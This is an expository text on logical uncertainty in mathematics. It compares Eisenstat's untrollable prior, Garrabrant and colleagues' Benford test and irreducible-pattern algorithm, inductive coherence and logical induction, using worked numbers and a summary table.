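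A troll cannot push the value of A below μ(A) or above 1 − μ(not-A) as long as a truth table cannot settle A from the theorems so far. The lower limit holds because the next draw might be A, and the upper limit holds because it might be not-A.

To compare the two ways of updating, suppose A and not-A each have weight 1/4, and sentences about distant digits of π share the other half. "The first of these digits is even" and its negation get 1/8 each, the corresponding pair for the second digit gets 1/16 each, and so on, with a negligible amount left for all other sentences. The troll again proves, for each digit, that A implies the digit's true parity.

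| Conditionals proved | Value of A, conditioning on the theorem alone | Value of A, Eisenstat's update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.35 |

With Eisenstat's update, the value tends to ½ ln 2, or about 0.347. Later conditionals hardly matter, because the process will probably draw A or not-A before it draws anything about those digits.

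The same reasoning shows that the values converge whatever order the theorems arrive in. Suppose μ(A) is 0.01, and take a finite set of sentences that has all but 0.0001 of the total weight. The chance of drawing a sentence outside the set before A is at most about 1%. The sentences in the set can be true or false in only finitely many combinations, so eventually new theorems stop ruling any out. After that, new theorems can change the value of A only slightly, and we can make the possible change as small as we like by choosing a larger set.

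The limit depends on which theorems eventually arrive, but not on their order. If every theorem of PA arrives, the limit is a coherent function for PA. A program can calculate the values at each stage to any stated accuracy, although it can't do so for the limit.

### What the prior gives up

The limits on a troll are weak for most sentences. The weights add up to 1, so fewer than 100 sentences can have a weight above 0.01. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* pointed out that for all the rest, the guarantee still allows swings between 0.01 and 0.99. The builder can protect a chosen finite list of sentences, but not an infinite family of similar ones.

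Another commenter called the method "a bit cheaty", because it assumes that theorems come from a fixed random process and never revises this assumption. After a thousand conditionals about A, the prior still treats the next theorem as an ordinary random draw. The fixed assumption keeps the values stable, but it also prevents the prior from learning anything about how the theorems are chosen.

*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* raises two further problems. Because the prior respects truth tables exactly, it can't be unsure about a complicated formula built from "and", "or" and "not", even if checking the formula would take longer than anyone could wait. The prior also can't learn to trust a program after checking many of its outputs, as the version of Demski's prior that draws programs can.

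The post proposes sampling programs that accept or reject sequences of sentences within a time limit, then dropping each program that rejects a theorem once it arrives. Its author admits a gap in the method, which is that a rule that has worked so far may later reject both a sentence and its negation. The prior therefore comes to assign a probability near 1 to the rule eventually ceasing to apply.

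### The Benford test

A measure can resist trolls without giving good estimates, as one that assigned 1/2 to every unsettled sentence would. The next test uses sentences that seem to be true with a stable frequency but follow no other pattern.

Benford's law is the observation that in many collections of numbers, the first digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 0.301 for 1 and 0.046 for 9. Powers of 3 provably follow the law in the long run, and 6 of the first 20 begin with 1.

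Garrabrant and colleagues build their test in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* from powers of 3 written 3↑ⁿ3. The first is 3³, or 27, and the second is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes, and its first digit will probably never be known. Each later number is vastly larger than the one before it.

For each n, the measure has to give a value to the sentence "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is 1" within a time limit. It passes if these values approach log₁₀ 2, about 0.30103, as n grows. The time limit can be extremely long, but the numbers eventually outgrow any permitted limit, so the measure can't calculate all the answers.

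The test needs an infinite list because any program that searches through all proofs will eventually get a single digit right. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* therefore proposes asking harder questions as the program gets more time. Someone could easily cheat by building 0.30103 into the program, so a stricter, generalised test requires the program to find the right frequency for every list of a certain kind.

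### Irreducible patterns

The generalised test uses lists on which no quick rule can do better than the overall frequency. Each sentence on the list must be provable or refutable, and a program must be able to recognise members of the list within the time limit. Now take any program of k bits that selects some of these sentences within the time limit, and let r be the share of theorems among the first m that it selects. The list is an irreducible pattern with probability p if some constant c satisfies

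|r − p| < c × k × √(log log m) / √m

for every such program and every m from 3 up to the number of sentences it selects.

With c = 1 and a 10-bit program, r may differ from p by about 0.15 after 10,000 sentences, but by only about 0.016 after a million. The formula allows a larger difference for longer programs because there are more of them, and some will match the early answers by luck. Garrabrant and colleagues chose the formula so that if tosses of a biased coin decided which sentences were provable, the list would be an irreducible pattern with probability 1.

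The first digits of the ordinary powers 3¹, 3², 3³ and so on do not form such a pattern if the time limit is long enough to calculate them, because a short program could then select exactly the powers that begin with 1. In that case r would be 1 instead of 0.301.

### An algorithm that learns the frequency

The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues propose treats the problem as one of choosing a reference class. To estimate the chance of rain tomorrow, we might look at all days, at days in October, or at October days with low air pressure. The algorithm looks for a simple class that contains the sentence and has no subclass with a clearly different frequency. For the N-th sentence in a fixed list of all sentences, it works as follows:

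1. Consider each possible value P from 0/N, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1.
2. List the programs of fewer than log N bits that accept the sentence within the time limit. Each can serve as a reference class X or as a challenger Y.
3. For each pair X and Y, go through the earlier sentences that both programs accept, and stop at the first one that the proof search cannot settle in time. Let Q be the number settled and F the share of them that are theorems.
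4. Give the combination of P, X and Y a penalty, equal to the larger of K(X) and |F − P| × √Q / (K(Y) × √(log log Q)), where K is a program's length in bits.
5. For each P and Y, use the X with the smallest penalty. Then give P the largest of the resulting penalties over all Y, and output the P for which this is smallest.

Suppose X has 20 bits, Y has 5 bits, and 30% of the settled sentences are theorems. After 10,000 sentences, the penalty for this pair is 20 for both P = 0.3 and P = 0.5, because the mismatch for 0.5 is only 2.7. After 100 million sentences, the penalty is still 20 for 0.3 but about 234 for 0.5.

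Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the algorithm's values approach p on every irreducible pattern with probability p. If X is the pattern itself and P is close to p, the penalty stays below a fixed number, because no challenger picks out a subclass with a very different frequency. If P stays away from p, the pattern itself serves as the challenger. The sentences it shares with any short X have a frequency close to p, so the mismatch with P grows without limit as more answers come in. A long X does not help, because its length adds to the penalty.

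The proof for the original Benford test assumes, without proof, that the sentences about 3↑ⁿ3 form an irreducible pattern with probability log₁₀ 2. Nobody has even proved that these powers of 3 follow Benford's law. Garrabrant and colleagues think the exact choice of numbers matters little, because any sequence that grew fast enough and followed the law would work.

The result also doesn't establish how soon the values become accurate. The two answers we know for this list are 2 and 7, so both sentences are false, and we will probably never know the third answer. A builder can run a more practical version of the test with products of two secret 50-digit primes. For each product, the measure gets one second to assign a value to the sentence that the smaller prime ends in 7, which should be true about a quarter of the time. The tester, who knows the primes, checks whether the values are close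 to 0.25.

### Why exact measures and simple proof scores fail

PA proves or refutes every sentence in the Benford test, so a coherent function gives each of them the value 1 or 0. These values cannot converge to 0.301, even if 30.1% of them are ones, so the function fails the test. Any measure that assigns 1 to theorems and 0 to refutable sentences fails for the same reason, whether or not it is additive.

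The simple proof-weight score fails differently, because it stays at 1/2 for every unsettled sentence. If 30.1% of the sentences are true, its average squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.21 for a measure that always gives 0.301.

A belief function supports neither the sentence nor its negation until the search settles the sentence. Before then, it gives the sentence a betting price of 1/2 if we list two options or 1/9 if we list nine, and neither is close to 0.301.

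### Relations between undecided sentences

One weakness of the algorithm for the Benford test is that Garrabrant and colleagues did not try to make it satisfy the probability axioms in the limit. As we add more pairs of "not" to a sentence, the algorithm's values approach 1 if the sentence is provable and 0 if it is refutable. If the sentence is independent, it is unclear whether the values converge.

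The requirements this algorithm meets are compatible with those a coherent function meets, but *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* points out that they are hard to combine, because no method can determine which sentences are independent of PA. We therefore can't just use the algorithm for sentences that PA settles and a coherent function for the rest.

A third test checks whether the values are consistent with each other before anyone knows the answers. Suppose a program takes a number n and prints 0, prints 1, or runs for ever. "It prints 0 on input n" and "it prints 1 on input n" cannot both be true, so their values should add up to at most 1. Even if the values converge to a coherent function, their sum can exceed 1 at a given stage.

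To run the test, we write a fast program that lists groups of sentences whose values should satisfy a given relation. We choose the groups so that the proofs get longer much faster than the sentences do, then check the values of the n-th group at stage n. The measure fails if these values keep violating the relation however large n gets, even if each group's values satisfy it once the proofs are found.

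Garrabrant defined uniform coherence in 2015. It requires "that the limiting process respects relations between sentences". His first version covered only relations that a program could identify quickly. The revised version covers every kind of pattern, but allows more time for those that take longer to express.

Inductive coherence, from the 2016 paper of that name, is a closely related condition for lists that a program can write out in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues require three things:

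- The value of 0 = 1 approaches 0.
- If each sentence on a list implies the next, the value of the n-th sentence at stage n converges.
- If T proves for every n that exactly one of the n-th sentences on three lists is true, their values at stage n approach a total of 1.

These results follow mostly from the condition on three lists. Suppose T proves that Aₙ and Bₙ are equivalent for every n, though the proofs may be extremely long. Exactly one of Aₙ, not-Aₙ and 0 = 1 is true, and so is exactly one of Bₙ, not-Aₙ and 0 = 1. The sum of the values at stage n approaches 1 for each triple, so the difference between the values of Aₙ and Bₙ approaches 0. If every Aₙ is a theorem, we can apply the condition to Aₙ and two copies of 0 = 1, and the value of Aₙ approaches 1.

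The condition on implications also makes the value of "there are exactly n pairs of twin primes" at stage n approach 0 as n grows. The sentence "there are between 1 and n pairs" implies the same sentence with n + 1 in place of n, so its value converges. Since the sentences "there are exactly n pairs", for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, exclude one another, each new number of pairs adds less and less to that value.

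A single sentence repeated forever also counts as a list, so the conditions imply that every sentence's value converges and that the limits form a coherent function. If a troll can keep a Bayesian reasoner's values swinging by choosing the order in which theorems arrive, the reasoner therefore can't be inductively coherent for that order.

The version of Demski's prior that draws programs meets these conditions if its approximation checks consistency carefully enough. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* credits the main idea of the proof to Benja Fallenstein. Some short program prints, for every n, the theorem that exactly one of Aₙ, Bₙ and Cₙ is true. As the number of draws grows, the approximation becomes almost certain to draw this program and to have rejected any earlier program that conflicts with it. Later draws then settle Aₙ, Bₙ and Cₙ one by one, consistently with the theorem, even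 though the approximation has not proved it.

Even an early stage can require a great deal of computation. At stage n, the approximation in *Inductive Coherence* uses 2ⁿ random strings of 2ⁿ bits each. Stage 5 therefore uses 1,024 random bits, and calculating a value exactly would mean averaging over about 10³⁰⁸ combinations.

Values can be consistent with each other and still miss the right frequencies, as in the example that assigns 0.91 to one possible value of a digit of π and 0.01 to each of the others. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* presented inductive coherence as a solution to one half of the problem and a separate paper on learning from long-delayed answers as a solution to the other, but a unified method had not yet been found. Logical induction later combined the two kinds of guarantee.

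### How the constructions compare

The table covers behaviour in the long run. An asterisk marks an entry inferred from the definitions and not stated in a published result.

| Construction | New theorems in any order | Benford test | Relations before proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact coherent function, including Demski's prior | Passes, because every theorem already has the value 1* | Fails: 1 or 0 for each sentence | Passes, but no program can compute the values for PA |
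| Support, approximated by proof search without renormalising | Passes, because the lower bounds only rise* | Fails: 0 for every unsettled sentence* | Fails: even easily listed theorems stay at 0 until the search finds a proof* |
| Simple proof-weight score | Passes, because independent sentences stay at 1/2* | Fails: 1/2 for every unsettled sentence* | Fails: nine exclusive sentences can total 4.5* |
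| Computable prior that conditions on each theorem | Fails | No general guarantee* | Fails for some orders of theorems* |
| Eisenstat's prior | Passes, with weak limits for most sentences | No known guarantee* | Exact for truth-table relations; no known guarantee for others* |
| Algorithm for the Benford test | Unknown for independent sentences | Passes if the list is an irreducible pattern | Passes for lists of theorems, but has no general guarantee* |
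| Inductively coherent version of Demski's prior | Passes, because its limit is fixed* | No known guarantee | Passes |
| Logical inductor | Prices converge for every computable order, but the limits may depend on the order* | Passes if the list looks random to efficient programs* | Passes for relations that an efficient program can list |
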